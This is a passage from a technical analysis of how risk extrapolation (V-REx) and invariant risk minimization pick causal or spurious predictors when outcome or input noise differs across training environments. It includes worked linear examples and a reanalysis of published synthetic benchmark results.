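The paper also gives two conditions for its limit to be causal. The mean of Y given its causes must be the same in both environments, and so must the average product of each input with the causal predictor's error. A and B meet the first condition but fail the second, because the average of X2 · N_Y is 1 in A and 4 in B.

So the case against the anticausal predictor depends on the flip, or on some other change in how Y affects X2. The data from A and B give no evidence of such a change, because X2 follows the same equation in both. Anyone who prefers the causal predictor here is relying on outside knowledge that Y's effect on X2 could easily change.

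### When the noise in the effect changes too

Few real environments will differ in a single variance. Keep the variance of N1 fixed, and let σ_Y² rise by δ from the first environment to the second while σ2² falls by D. With w = v = 1, the gap is (1 − b)²δ − b²D. Setting it to zero and writing r = δ/D gives

```
b = √r/(1 + √r)
```

If r ≠ 1, there is a second solution, b = √r/(√r − 1). Its risk is higher because both b and 1 − b are larger in absolute value.

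The square root makes exact equality sensitive to small differences in outcome noise. If δ is 1% of D, b is about 0.09, and for b to be 0.01, δ must be about 0.01% of D.

How much this hurts performance depends on the comparison. In the table below, N2 has variance 4 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and N_Y has variance 1 in the first. The test environment is the flip.

| Variance of N_Y in the second environment | b with equal risks | b with pooled training | Risk after the flip, equal risks | Risk after the flip, pooled |
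|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 2.08 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The penalty still removes most of the harm from X2 when outcome noise differs by 3%, but almost none of it once the noise doubles.

Sampling error has a similar effect even when the true noise variances are equal. If N_Y has variance 1 in both environments and each environment has 1,000 observations, the two sample variances typically differ by about 0.06. If D = 3 and the difference has the unfavorable sign, equal sample risks imply b of roughly 0.13. Sampling error in the risks shrinks like n^(−1/2), and b scales with the square root of that error, so b shrinks like n^(−1/4), which is also the rate in the better of the two bounds that Wang and colleagues prove.

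If both variances rise, by δ and D, the gap is (1 − b)²δ + b²D. This is positive for every b, so no predictor equalizes the risks. Both REx objectives then grow without limit as the penalty does, but their minimizers still converge, to the predictor with the smallest gap:

```
b = δ/(δ + D)
```

Here a small amount of unequal outcome noise has a much smaller effect. A ratio of 1% makes b about 0.01, roughly a ninth of its value when the variances move in opposite directions. If both variances go from 1 to 4, b is 1/2 at every penalty strength, as it is with pooled training.

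Noise in the recorded outcome has a different effect when X2 responds to the true value, as the symptom of kidney disease responds to a patient's actual creatinine. If only the variance of the recording error rises, by δ, every predictor's risk rises by δ, and V-REx gives the same predictor as pooled training. If the noise in X2 also rises, by D, the risk gap is δ + b²D, which is smallest at b = 0, so the limit is the causal predictor. But if the noise in X2 falls by D, the gap is δ − b²D, and equal risks require b = √r. An imprecise instrument that is harmless by itself can therefore lead V-REx to put weight on a spurious feature when the noise in that feature falls as the recording error rises.

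### Underfitting and irreducible noise

A predictor can have a high risk in an environment because it uses the inputs badly there (underfitting) or because the outcome is hard to predict from those inputs however well they are used (irreducible risk). Training can reduce only the underfitting, but V-REx and MM-REx depend only on the total risk. They therefore penalize a gap of 3 between A and B equally whether the predictor fits B poorly or B is noisier. For example, the predictor that always outputs zero has risks of 2 in A and 5 in B, and the causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4, so both get the same penalty even though the first ignores X1 and the second uses it perfectly.

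An example without any spurious feature shows how far this confusion can go. Let X1 be the only input, and let N1 and N_Y have variances 4 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 4 in the other. The predictor aX1 has risks

```
4(1 − a)² + 1   and   (1 − a)² + 4
```

The two risks are equal only if a = 0 or a = 2. V-REx keeps the causal value a = 1 up to β = 10/9. For larger β, a moves toward 0 or 2. In the limit of large β, the predictor either always outputs zero or doubles X1, and its risk is 5 in both environments. The causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4, so the penalty has made predictions worse in both. It equalizes the risks by adding more error in the environment where Y was easier to predict.

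*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that REx does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise, and so can force equally bad predictions everywhere. The paper presents this as a trade-off, because a model with limited capacity may fit rare inputs poorly, and a penalty on the gap in risk can make training devote more of that capacity to them.

An example from its appendix shows the advantage. A model has to label each input A or B without any useful information about it, so it can only choose how often to give each answer. Suppose mislabeling an A gives a loss of 3 and mislabeling a B gives a loss of 1. If 10% of inputs are A in one training environment and 20% in the other, a model trained on the pooled data always answers B. Its risks are 0.3 and 0.6 in those environments, but its risk would be 2.7 in an environment where 90% of inputs are A. Equal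 risks require answering B a quarter of the time, and the risk is then 0.75 whatever the share of A inputs. Here the gap in risk comes from how often the model gives each answer, so changing that can close the gap without relying on anything fragile.

The proof by Eastwood and colleagues assumes that the outcome noise is equal across environments. The risk splits into the mean square of the outcome noise and an excess part that depends on the coefficients. Under this assumption, the first part is the same in every environment, so the predictor with the lowest risk also has the lowest excess. With unequal noise, a predictor can have equal excess in two environments but unequal risks. For example, the causal predictor has zero excess over the best use of X1 in both A and B, but its risks there differ.

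The confusion also affects methods without negative weights. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out that the noisiest environment can dominate when training minimizes the largest mean squared error across environments. The k = 0 row in the table of penalty paths is an example. They also consider minimizing the largest regret, which is the risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that the chosen class of predictors can attain there.

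The data contain information that the risks leave out. Comparing least-squares slopes could reveal that the slope of Y on X1 is the same in A and B, while the slope of Y on X2 differs. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) takes a related approach, penalizing differences between the derivatives of the losses. Its stated reason is that the losses need not be equal at the best solution, because the irreducible error may change or there may be an intervention on the target.

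### Is it reasonable to rule out changes to Y?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defends its assumption of a fixed mechanism for Y as a mild restriction. It says a suitably designed variant of REx might work when only the mean of Y given its causes is fixed, but leaves this to future work.

The restriction is easiest to defend when an experimenter creates the environments by acting on the measured inputs. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* uses such data from human retinal cells to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. One training environment contains 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention, and the other contains 1,120 cells in which experimenters intervened on one of four predictor genes. They did not intervene directly on the response gene, and they measured its activity the same way in all cells.

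But the mechanism can change even when nobody intervenes on Y, because N_Y contains every cause of Y that is missing from the inputs. Suppose that Y = X1 + H + E, where H is an unmeasured cause and E has variance 0.5. If H has variance 0.5 in one environment and 3.5 in another, then N_Y = H + E has variances 1 and 4, as in A and B. Only H changed, but the effect on REx is the same as if someone had intervened on Y. In the cell data, an intervention on a gene outside the nine predictors could have this effect if that gene regulates the response.

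The assumption is harder to justify when no experimenter creates the environments. The REx paper notes that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, differences in noise arise naturally from randomness in the environment and in the agent's behavior. Some later work drops the restriction. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) develops theory for interventions on the response alone and on the response and predictors together.

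The formulas for mixed shifts show roughly how closely the assumption must hold. With exactly equal risks, the weight on X2 stays below 0.1 only if the change in outcome noise is less than about 1.2% of the change in the effect's noise when the two move in opposite directions, or less than about 11% when they move in the same direction. For the Malaysian creatinine measurements, the larger variance was about 1.8 times the smaller, after allowing for patients' own fluctuations. If the outcome noise variances in the running example had this ratio, with the smaller equal to 1, the variance of N2 would have to fall by about 65 to meet the stricter limit.

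## How invariant risk minimization responds to the same data

V-REx and MM-REx go wrong when outcome noise is unequal because they compare total risks. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, instead checks whether the best way to predict the outcome from a set of features is the same in every environment. On data from A and B, this criterion selects the causal predictor only because the outcome noise differs.

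### From a two-level problem to one gradient

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. The features Φ summarize the inputs, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Training solves

```
minimize     Σ R_e(w(Φ))    over Φ and w
subject to   w minimizes R_e(w(Φ)) in every environment e
```

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains a minimization of its own. Under squared loss, the risk splits into two terms:

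```
R_e(w(Φ)) = E_e[(w(Φ) − E_e[Y | Φ])²] + E_e[Var_e(Y | Φ)]
```

Only the first term depends on w. It is zero when w(Φ) equals the conditional mean of Y given the features, so one w can be optimal in every environment only if that conditional mean is the same function in all of them. The second term is the irreducible risk for those features, which can be 1 in A and 4 in B without affecting the constraint. The final predictor must have zero regret in each environment, compared with other final predictors that use the same features, but its risk may differ between environments.

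Nested minimizations are hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with a simpler objective, IRMv1. Here the final predictor only multiplies its input by a number w, which stays fixed at 1. The penalty is the squared slope of the risk with respect to that number:

```
IRMv1 = Σ ( R_e(f) + λ g_e² )

g_e = d/dw E_e[(w f − Y)²] at w = 1
    = 2 E_e[(f − Y) f]
```

If g_e is positive, shrinking all predictions slightly would reduce the risk in environment e. If it is negative, enlarging them slightly would reduce the risk, and if it is zero, no rescaling would.

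Arjovsky and colleagues show why a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best final predictor for each environment, works badly. Suppose the features are X1 and cX2 for a small number c. The best final predictor undoes the scaling by giving cX2 a huge weight, so the distance grows without limit as c approaches zero, but it drops to zero at c = 0, which is the solution they want. The slope changes smoothly there. They also prove that a single multiplier is enough for linear predictors with convex losses. A coefficient vector satisfies g_e = 0 in every environment exactly when it comes from linear features and a final linear predictor that satisfy the original constraint.

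### Two equations for two coefficients

For the predictor aX1 + bX2, substituting the structural equations of the running example gives

```
g_e / 2 = (a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1) σ_Y,e² + b²
```

At the causal predictor (1, 0), all three terms are zero for any σ_Y,e², because the error is N_Y, which is independent of X1 however large the noise is. At the anticausal predictor (0, 1), the gradient is 2 in both environments, because shrinking X2 would improve the prediction. The anticausal predictor, which V-REx approaches in A and B, therefore fails the IRM test in both.

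Now require the gradient to vanish in A and in B. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

```
3b(b − 1) = 0
```

so b is 0 or 1. If b = 1, the equation for A becomes a² + a + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. If b = 0, it becomes a(a − 1) = 0. Only (0, 0) and (1, 0) remain. Their total risks over the two environments are 7 and 5, so IRM selects the causal predictor.

The two equations differ only because A and B have different outcome noise. If the noise were the same, the equations would be identical, and an ellipse of coefficients would satisfy them, including the best predictor for the single distribution that A and B would then share.

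Arjovsky and colleagues' example, in which the noise of X1 and Y changes together, also has unequal outcome noise. With variances of 10 and 20, its two gradient equations reduce to b² = 0 and a(a − 1) = 0, with the same two solutions.

### The path to the causal predictor has a jump

These solutions apply when the penalty is infinitely strong. With a finite λ, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective in A and B moves as follows.

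| λ | a | b | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 6.70 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 7.91 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 3.79 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.01 |

A weak penalty makes the predictor worse than pooled training after the flip. The pooled predictor has gradients of 0.61 in A and −0.61 in B, and putting even more weight on X2 shrinks them with the least increase in training risk. Near λ = 7, the minimum jumps close to the causal predictor. As λ increases further, b shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

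The objective has several local minima, so gradient descent may not find the lowest one. On the line b = 1/2, the objective is at least 1.75 + 1.125λ, while at the pooled predictor it is 1.43 + 0.75λ. Gradient descent with small steps only lowers the objective, so if it starts at the pooled predictor, it doesn't cross that line for any λ. With a large λ, it ends near (−0.32, 0.82), where the risk after the flip is 8.6. Starting at (0, 0) with a large λ doesn't help, because that point has no penalty either and training stays close to it.

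Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that IRMv1's optimization problem is nonconvex and sensitive to initialization. Training may therefore miss the IRMv1 minimum, even though it is the right predictor. The V-REx objective is convex on the same data, so training reliably reaches its minimum, which is the wrong predictor.

### What the environments have to change

If environments differ only in the noise of the effect, as A and C do, the two gradient equations give 3b² = 0, and IRM again selects the causal predictor. If only the variance of X1 differs, four predictors pass the test, and IRM selects (1/2, 1/2) because it has the lowest risk of the four. A better test of the conditional mean would not change this, because the mean of Y given both inputs is (X1 + X2)/2 in both environments. V-REx also selects (1/2, 1/2) in this case.

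When several variances change, let σ_Y² rise by δ and the variance of N2 rise by D. Subtracting the gradient equations gives

```
b · ((b − 1)δ + bD) = 0
```

so either b = 0 or b = δ/(δ + D). If the noise in the effect falls from 4 to 1 while the outcome noise stays at 1 or rises to as much as 4, as in the earlier table of mixed shifts, the second value never gives a real predictor with lower total risk. IRM selects the causal predictor for every row of that table. The equal-risk solution had put a weight of up to 0.5 on X2.

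Changes in the same direction are a bigger problem for IRM. If both variances go from 1 to 4 between environments, the best weight on X2 stays at 1/2 because it depends only on their ratio, so (1/2, 1/2) is optimal in both environments. IRM therefore selects (1/2, 1/2) over the causal predictor, as V-REx does, even though that predictor's risk after the flip is 3.5.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the same kind of cancellation to prove that IRM can fail in classification. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and an unstable feature has mean μ_e times the label and variance σ_e². The best weight on such a feature is 2μ_e/σ_e². If μ_e and σ_e² are both 1 in one environment and both 4 in another, the weight is 2 in both, so the feature passes IRM's test although its relation to the label has changed. With many unstable features,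 some combination of them has this property whenever the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many unstable features as environments. The resulting predictor has a lower training risk than the one that uses only stable features.

With only two environments, the noise variances needn't be exactly proportional. If N_Y goes from variance 1 to 2 while N2 goes from 1 to 4, the alternative value is b = 1/4, and the predictor (0.86, 0.25) has zero gradient in both environments. Its total training risk is 2.03, compared with 3 for the causal predictor, so IRM selects it. Its risk after the flip is 1.78, better than the 2.59 of pooled training but worse than the causal predictor's 1. A third environment removes this solution if the three pairs of noise variances don't lie on a straight line, and environment C meets that condition.

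A stricter test from Fan and colleagues can reject the predictor (0.86, 0.25) with two environments. It penalizes correlation between the error and each input that the predictor uses, while IRMv1 considers only the error's correlation with the prediction as a whole. To pass, the predictor would have to be the best combination of X1 and X2 in both environments, but the best weight on X2 is 1/2 in one and 1/3 in the other. The test would still accept (1/2, 1/2) in the proportional case, where the conditional mean is stable.

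Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance found in training carries over to all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the rank of the linear features. This condition, which they call pessimistic, means more than three environments for the running example, although A and B suffice. For classification, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM does need more environments than there are unstable features in their model.

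### Predictors that pass the gradient test by accident

With normally distributed data and linear predictors, the gradient test agrees with the original condition on the conditional mean, because the mean of Y given a prediction is a multiple of that prediction. They can disagree on other data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a version of Colored MNIST with only two inputs, each +1 or −1. X1 represents shape and differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. X2 represents color and differs from the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

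The gradient conditions are quadratic equations in the predictor's four output values. Four predictors satisfy them: the zero predictor, the one that uses only shape, and two that use color. Losses in the table are half the squared error. In the test environment, color disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
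| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than pooled training in the test environment. When X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, it predicts 0.29, but the mean label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. A flexible final predictor would expose this difference, but a single multiplier can't because errors at different inputs cancel in the average.

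Adding more training environments doesn't solve the problem if color is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them, because any two already determine which predictors pass. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, with 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than the exact calculation predicts, but IRMv1 no longer had the advantage it has on the standard version.

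None of this depends on unequal outcome noise. The shape input is equally reliable in every environment, so the shape-only predictor, which is the right one, has equal risks and V-REx would find it. IRM's tolerance for unequal noise therefore doesn't make it the safer method in general.

Kamath and colleagues also note that an invariant predictor's loss may vary across environments, for example when additive noise differs in regression. They consider this acceptable as long as the same invariant predictor is best in every environment. The running example meets that condition because, within each environment, outcome noise adds the same amount to the risks of the causal predictor and the zero predictor. The causal predictor's risk is therefore always lower by exactly the variance of X1.

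In another of their examples, the ranking of predictors does change across environments. The mean label is 0.3X1 given X1 and 0.3X2 given X2 in every environment, so both 0.3X1 and 0.3X2 pass IRM's test. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes how often X2 is zero and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects 0.3X2, whose loss can reach 0.50 elsewhere. The ranking changes because of the distribution of X2 rather than the noise around the prediction, but the difficulty is similar. IRM uses training risks to choose among invariant predictors, and their ranking may not hold in other environments.

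### The cost of noise in finite samples

On finite data, the gradient at the causal predictor is not exactly zero. It is −2 times the sample average of X1 · N_Y, which has mean zero and variance

```
4 σ1² σ_Y,e² / n
```

for n observations. In the running example that is 4/n in A and 16/n in B. With 1,000 observations in each environment, the gradient typically misses zero by 0.06 in A and 0.13 in B. Since the penalty squares it, B contributes four times as much to the expected penalty as A, although the causal predictor is correct in both. IRMv1 ignores the size of the noise only when it has unlimited data.

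With two environments and two coefficients, the predictor can adjust slightly and make both sample gradients zero. The resulting error in b has a standard deviation of about

```
√(σ_Y,A² + σ_Y,B²) / (|σ_Y,B² − σ_Y,A²| · √n)
```

For A and B with n = 1,000, this error is 0.024. If the variances were 1 and 1.8, the ratio for the Malaysian creatinine measurements, it would be 0.066. IRM is more precise when the noise levels differ more, because that difference identifies b. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/2), faster than V-REx's sampling error, which shrinks like n^(−1/4) when the true noise levels are equal.

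When there are more environments than coefficients, no predictor near the causal one can satisfy every sample equation exactly, but the zero predictor always does. Suppose there are ten environments, five like A and five like B. The causal predictor has a total risk of 25 and the zero predictor 35. After the best small adjustment of the coefficients, the expected penalty near the causal predictor is about 80λ/n. The zero predictor therefore has the lower penalized risk once λ exceeds roughly n/8, or 125 for n = 1,000. Since λ must also be above 7 to leave the wrong minimum, almost no usable values remain at around 50 observations per environment.

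Kamath and colleagues found the same collapse in their two-input problem. They took three environments from which IRM learns the right predictor and changed each disagreement rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. IRMv1 behaved almost as before at small λ, but as λ increased it abruptly switched to the zero predictor. They suggest letting λ grow with the sample size at a suitable rate. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyzes a version that accepts any predictor whose penalty is below a tolerance ε. This version needs more data when a candidate's penalty is close to ε, because sampling error can push the penalty to the wrong side. Unequal outcome noise makes ε harder to choose, because a tolerance that suits A may be too strict for B.

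Training on small batches also adds noise to the gradient, and squaring a noisy gradient overestimates the squared gradient on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches, whose errors are independent. At the causal predictor, the resulting estimate still has a standard deviation of 4/k in A and 16/k in B with batches of k fresh observations. If the batches come from a fixed data set, the method removes the bias from batch noise but not the bias from the data set's own sampling error.

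### Noise in the inputs defeats IRM

The causal predictor passes IRM's test because N_Y is independent of X1. Measurement error in X1, by contrast, changes the best coefficient on the recorded value. If the data contain X1 + M, where M has variance τ_e², that coefficient is

```
σ1² / (σ1² + τ_e²)
```

*Causal Dantzig* (2017), which proposes another estimator for data from several environments, discusses this shrinkage under its usual names, attenuation and regression dilution. If τ_e² is 0 in one environment and 1 in another, only a coefficient of zero passes the test in both, so IRM excludes the causal input.

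When the cause X1 is measured with noise M whose variance τ_e² differs across environments, IRM relies on the effect X2 instead, much as V-REx does when the outcome noise is unequal. Keep all other variances at 1, and let the predictor be a(X1 + M) + bX2. The gradient equations for the two environments differ only by the term a²τ_e², so satisfying both requires a = 0. The best predictor from X2 alone is (2/3)X2, which has risk 2/3 in both environments and 6 after the flip. V-REx gives the same predictor here because the risks also differ only by a²τ_e². A finite penalty weakens this shift toward X2. At (a, b) = (1, 0), the gradient is 2τ_e², so a measurement variance of 0.1 in one environment adds only 0.04λ to the objective.

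Differences in instrument precision are a problem for IRM when the instrument records an input, but not when it records the outcome. For example, suppose hospitals use creatinine analysers of differing precision. IRM would have no problem if the model predicted the creatinine reading from accurately measured causes. If the model instead used creatinine to predict something else, the best coefficient on creatinine would differ between hospitals.

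Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, prove that in a linear model with such input noise, the IRMv1 gradient is nonzero at the desired predictor in at least one environment. They also add noise to both inputs in the two-input problem of Kamath and colleagues, with a different mean and variance in each environment. The zero predictor is then the only linear predictor that passes the gradient test. Over a wide range of λ before it reaches zero, IRMv1 may rely more on the color input than it does without noise.

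Their networks on Colored MNIST show a similar loss. With clean training images, IRMv1 averaged 67.5% accuracy on clean test images over 100 runs, compared with 27.1% for pooled training. After they added noise of variance 0.5 to the images of one training environment, IRMv1 fell to 36.9%, while pooled training rose to 35.4%. Pixel noise also makes the digits harder to read, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the change in the best coefficient. Jin and colleagues propose a penalty on correlations as a remedy.

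*Causal Dantzig* tolerates a different set of errors. It requires the average product of each input and the causal predictor's error to be the same in every environment, but that average need not be zero. If the measurement error in X1 has the same variance τ² everywhere, the average for X1 is −τ² everywhere, and the method still finds the causal coefficient. It also allows the measurement error in Y to change between environments. But it fails on A and B, which violate its condition on X2.

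### Which guarantees cover unequal noise

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that IRM requires only an invariant conditional mean, while V-REx and several other successors assume an invariant conditional distribution. Some proofs about IRM also make the stronger assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that a solution of the two-level problem minimizes the worst-case risk, without assuming linear equations or normal noise. But it counts features as invariant only if the full distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. X1 doesn't meet this condition in A and B, so the theorem doesn't apply to the running example, even though IRM solves it.

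The outcome noise's contribution to the IRMv1 gradient also depends on which variables are inputs. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) derives the gradient for squared loss with a noise contribution of zero, which is correct when the noise is unrelated to all inputs. When X2 is an input, the noise contributes b(b − 1)σ_Y,e², the term that made it possible to identify the causal predictor from A and B.

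*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) analyzes nearly the same three equations and argues that large differences between training environments bring even pooled training close to the causal predictor. Zheng and Teng assume that the noise in the effect can grow while the outcome noise stays fixed. When the outcome noise differs between environments, the conclusion can reverse. For example, pooled training puts a weight of 1/2 on X2 with data from A alone, and 5/7 after adding B.

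Recent work on linear invariant prediction is more permissive. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) keeps the true coefficients fixed while the data distribution varies, and describes spurious variables by their average covariance with the outcome noise. Averaged over A and B, this covariance is 0 for X1 and 2.5 for X2, so it still distinguishes them when the noise is unequal.

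Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, predict a chosen quantile of Y instead of its conditional mean. They object that IRM needs at least as many environments as inputs, and instead penalize the predictor for using any input that is correlated with whether Y falls below the prediction. They prove that the invariant coefficients have the lowest worst-case quantile loss when the distribution may change in any way that preserves the chosen conditional quantile and keeps the average loss from the noise below a bound. This guarantee covers A and B for the median, since half the outcomes lie below X1 at every value of X1 in both, but not for the 95th percentile, which lies further above X1 in B than in A.

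## Experiments that compare the penalties under unequal noise

In theory, unequal outcome noise pushes REx toward predicting from the effects of Y, while IRM can usually still find the causal predictor. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares the two methods on eight synthetic tasks, four of which have unequal outcome noise. Arjovsky and colleagues originally designed the tasks to compare IRM with pooled training and with Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction (ICP).

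### Eight tasks built on one chain

The tasks keep the chain of the running example, but X1 is now a group of ten causes and X2 a group of ten effects. Each environment has 1,000 observations and a noise scale e of 0.2, 2 or 5. Noise that follows this scale has variance e², which is 0.04, 4 or 25, so the largest variance is 625 times the smallest.

A three-letter code describes each task:

| Position | Letter | Meaning |
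|---|---|---|
| First | F | Fully observed: no hidden confounders |
| First | P | Partially observed: ten hidden variables affect X1, Y and X2 |
| Second | O | Outcome noise stays the same, and the noise in X2 follows e |
| Second | E | Outcome noise follows e, and the noise in X2 stays the same |
| Third | U | Unscrambled: the inputs are X1 and X2 themselves |
| Third | S | Scrambled: each input is a mixture of causes and effects |

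FEU is therefore the closest to the running example. Scrambling multiplies the inputs by an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to a rotation. A linear predictor can undo the rotation, but a method that selects a subset of the inputs can no longer separate causes from effects.

In the released code, the noise in X1 varies with e in all eight tasks. This doesn't change the prediction for REx. With one variable per group and all coefficients equal to 1, equal risks still require the causal predictor in FOU and the anticausal predictor in FEU.

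Because the true weights are known, the experiments evaluate the estimated weights instead of the predictions. The causal error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true weights on X1. The non-causal error is the average squared estimated weight on X2, where the true weight is zero. Both errors would be 1 for the anticausal predictor in the running example.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's penalty strength by its risk in the environment with e = 5, and the REx experiments used the same settings. This selection method favors the causal predictor when outcome noise is equal across environments (FOU), but favors predicting from the effects when it is unequal (FEU). In the one-variable version, the best weight on X2 at e = 5 is 1/26 in FOU and 25/26 in FEU.

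### The printed definitions of O and E are swapped

The IRM paper defines the codes O and E the other way round. It gives "homoskedastic" Y-noise (O) the variance e² and "heteroskedastic" Y-noise (E) the variance 1. Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, repeats these definitions.

The printed definitions almost certainly contain a slip, since noise with variance e² differs between environments. In the source code, turning on a switch named "hetero" makes the noise in Y depend on e while the noise in X2 keeps variance 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* interprets the codes in the same way. The results also make sense only on this reading. Under the printed definitions, REx would have succeeded when outcome noise varied 625-fold and failed when it was constant, the opposite of what its risk formula implies.

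### The results

The table gives the average errors over seven trials.

| Task | Outcome noise | IRM, causal | REx, causal | IRM, non-causal | REx, non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU | equal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| POU | equal | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| FOS | equal | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| POS | equal | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FEU | unequal | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 19.15 |
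| PEU | unequal | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 46.72 |
| FES | unequal | 0.039 | 7.76 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PES | unequal | 0.051 | 8.36 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With equal outcome noise, IRM and REx both have errors below 0.01. With unequal noise, REx's non-causal error is about 190 times IRM's in FEU and about 470 times in PEU. IRM also does worse than with equal noise, as expected, because outcome noise adds to the sampling error of its gradient.

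Scrambling makes the true weight on almost every input nonzero, so there are probably no weights left to count as non-causal, and the "causal" column averages over all twenty. The zeros in the scrambled rows are therefore not a sign of success. The errors support this explanation. A rotation preserves the sum of squared errors, so the scrambled error should be close to the mean of the two unscrambled ones. For IRM, that mean is 0.054 in FEU, and the scrambled error in FES is 0.039. For REx, the mean is 9.6 and the scrambled error is 7.76. REx's error in FES therefore does not measure how well it estimates the causal weights in particular.

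The equal-noise rows are a weak test, because even pooled training would do well there. If v is the coefficient of Y in the equation for a single effect, the best weight on that effect is

```
v σ_Y² / (v² σ_Y² + σ_2²)
```

This weight is largest at v = σ_2/σ_Y, where it equals σ_Y/(2σ_2). For ten effects, the corresponding bound on the average squared weight is σ_Y²/(4σ_2²), with each variance averaged over the environments when training is pooled. With unlimited data, the non-causal error of pooled training is therefore at most 0.026 in FOU and 2.4 in FEU, whatever the coefficients. The published table leaves out pooled training, but REx's error of 19.15 is about eight times the FEU bound.

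The partially observed tasks labeled O don't have exactly equal outcome noise either. In the code, the hidden variables also depend on e and feed into Y, so the outcome noise rises together with the noise in the effects. The earlier formulas predict little harm when the effect noise rises much more than the outcome noise, which is consistent with REx's small errors in POU and POS.

### Can inverting random weights explain errors of 19 and 47?

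With a single effect, equal risks require the weight 1/v, which is large when v is small. With ten effects of a single outcome, the predictor could usually equalize the risks using smaller weights, because all ten effects would contribute. If their coefficients were standard normal, the smallest such weights would have an average square of about 0.01.

But in the code Y is itself a group of ten variables, and the target is their sum. A 10 × 10 matrix W carries Y into X2. To cancel the outcome noise, the predictor has to recover every component of Y, so its weights b on the effects must satisfy Wb = (1, …, 1). This means inverting W, and a random matrix can be close to singular. If its entries are independent normal variables with standard deviation τ, the average squared weight is

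```
1 / (τ² Z²)     with Z standard normal
```

Its median is 2.2/τ², and its mean is infinite because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero.

τ matters a great deal. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the weights only as Gaussian. In the code, they are either identity matrices or random matrices, whose entries have standard deviation 1/20 when there are ten causes and ten effects. Identity matrices would give the anticausal predictor an error of 1, so the REx runs apparently used random ones. With τ = 1/20, the median after full inversion would be about 880.

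So inversion can easily explain errors of 19 and 47. The errors are likely not larger because a finite penalty moves the predictor only part of the way, especially in directions where W is nearly singular. Still, the runs went further than least squares could. Even in the noisiest environment, where σ_Y² = 25, least squares keeps the average squared weight to at most 6.25. Reaching 19.15 would require an outcome noise variance of at least 77. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty acts like training in an environment noisier than any in the data.

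With small random weights, each true causal weight is a sum of ten small entries, with variance 10/400 = 0.025. A predictor that gave every cause zero weight would therefore have an average causal error of 0.025. REx's causal error of 0.039 in FEU is no better than that, but IRM's 0.005 is a real improvement.

### What seven trials can show

In FEU, REx averages 19.15 ± 3.30 and IRM averages 0.10 ± 0.02. The table doesn't specify whether the ± values are standard errors or standard deviations, but the gap between the averages is far too wide for that to matter. A single unlucky matrix doesn't account for REx's average either, because if one trial had dominated, the spread would be at least about as large as the average.

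Finer comparisons are less certain because there are only seven trials. REx's non-causal error is 19 without hidden confounders and 47 ± 12 with them, but this is not convincing evidence that confounding makes REx worse. There are also too few trials to rank the methods convincingly when outcome noise is equal.

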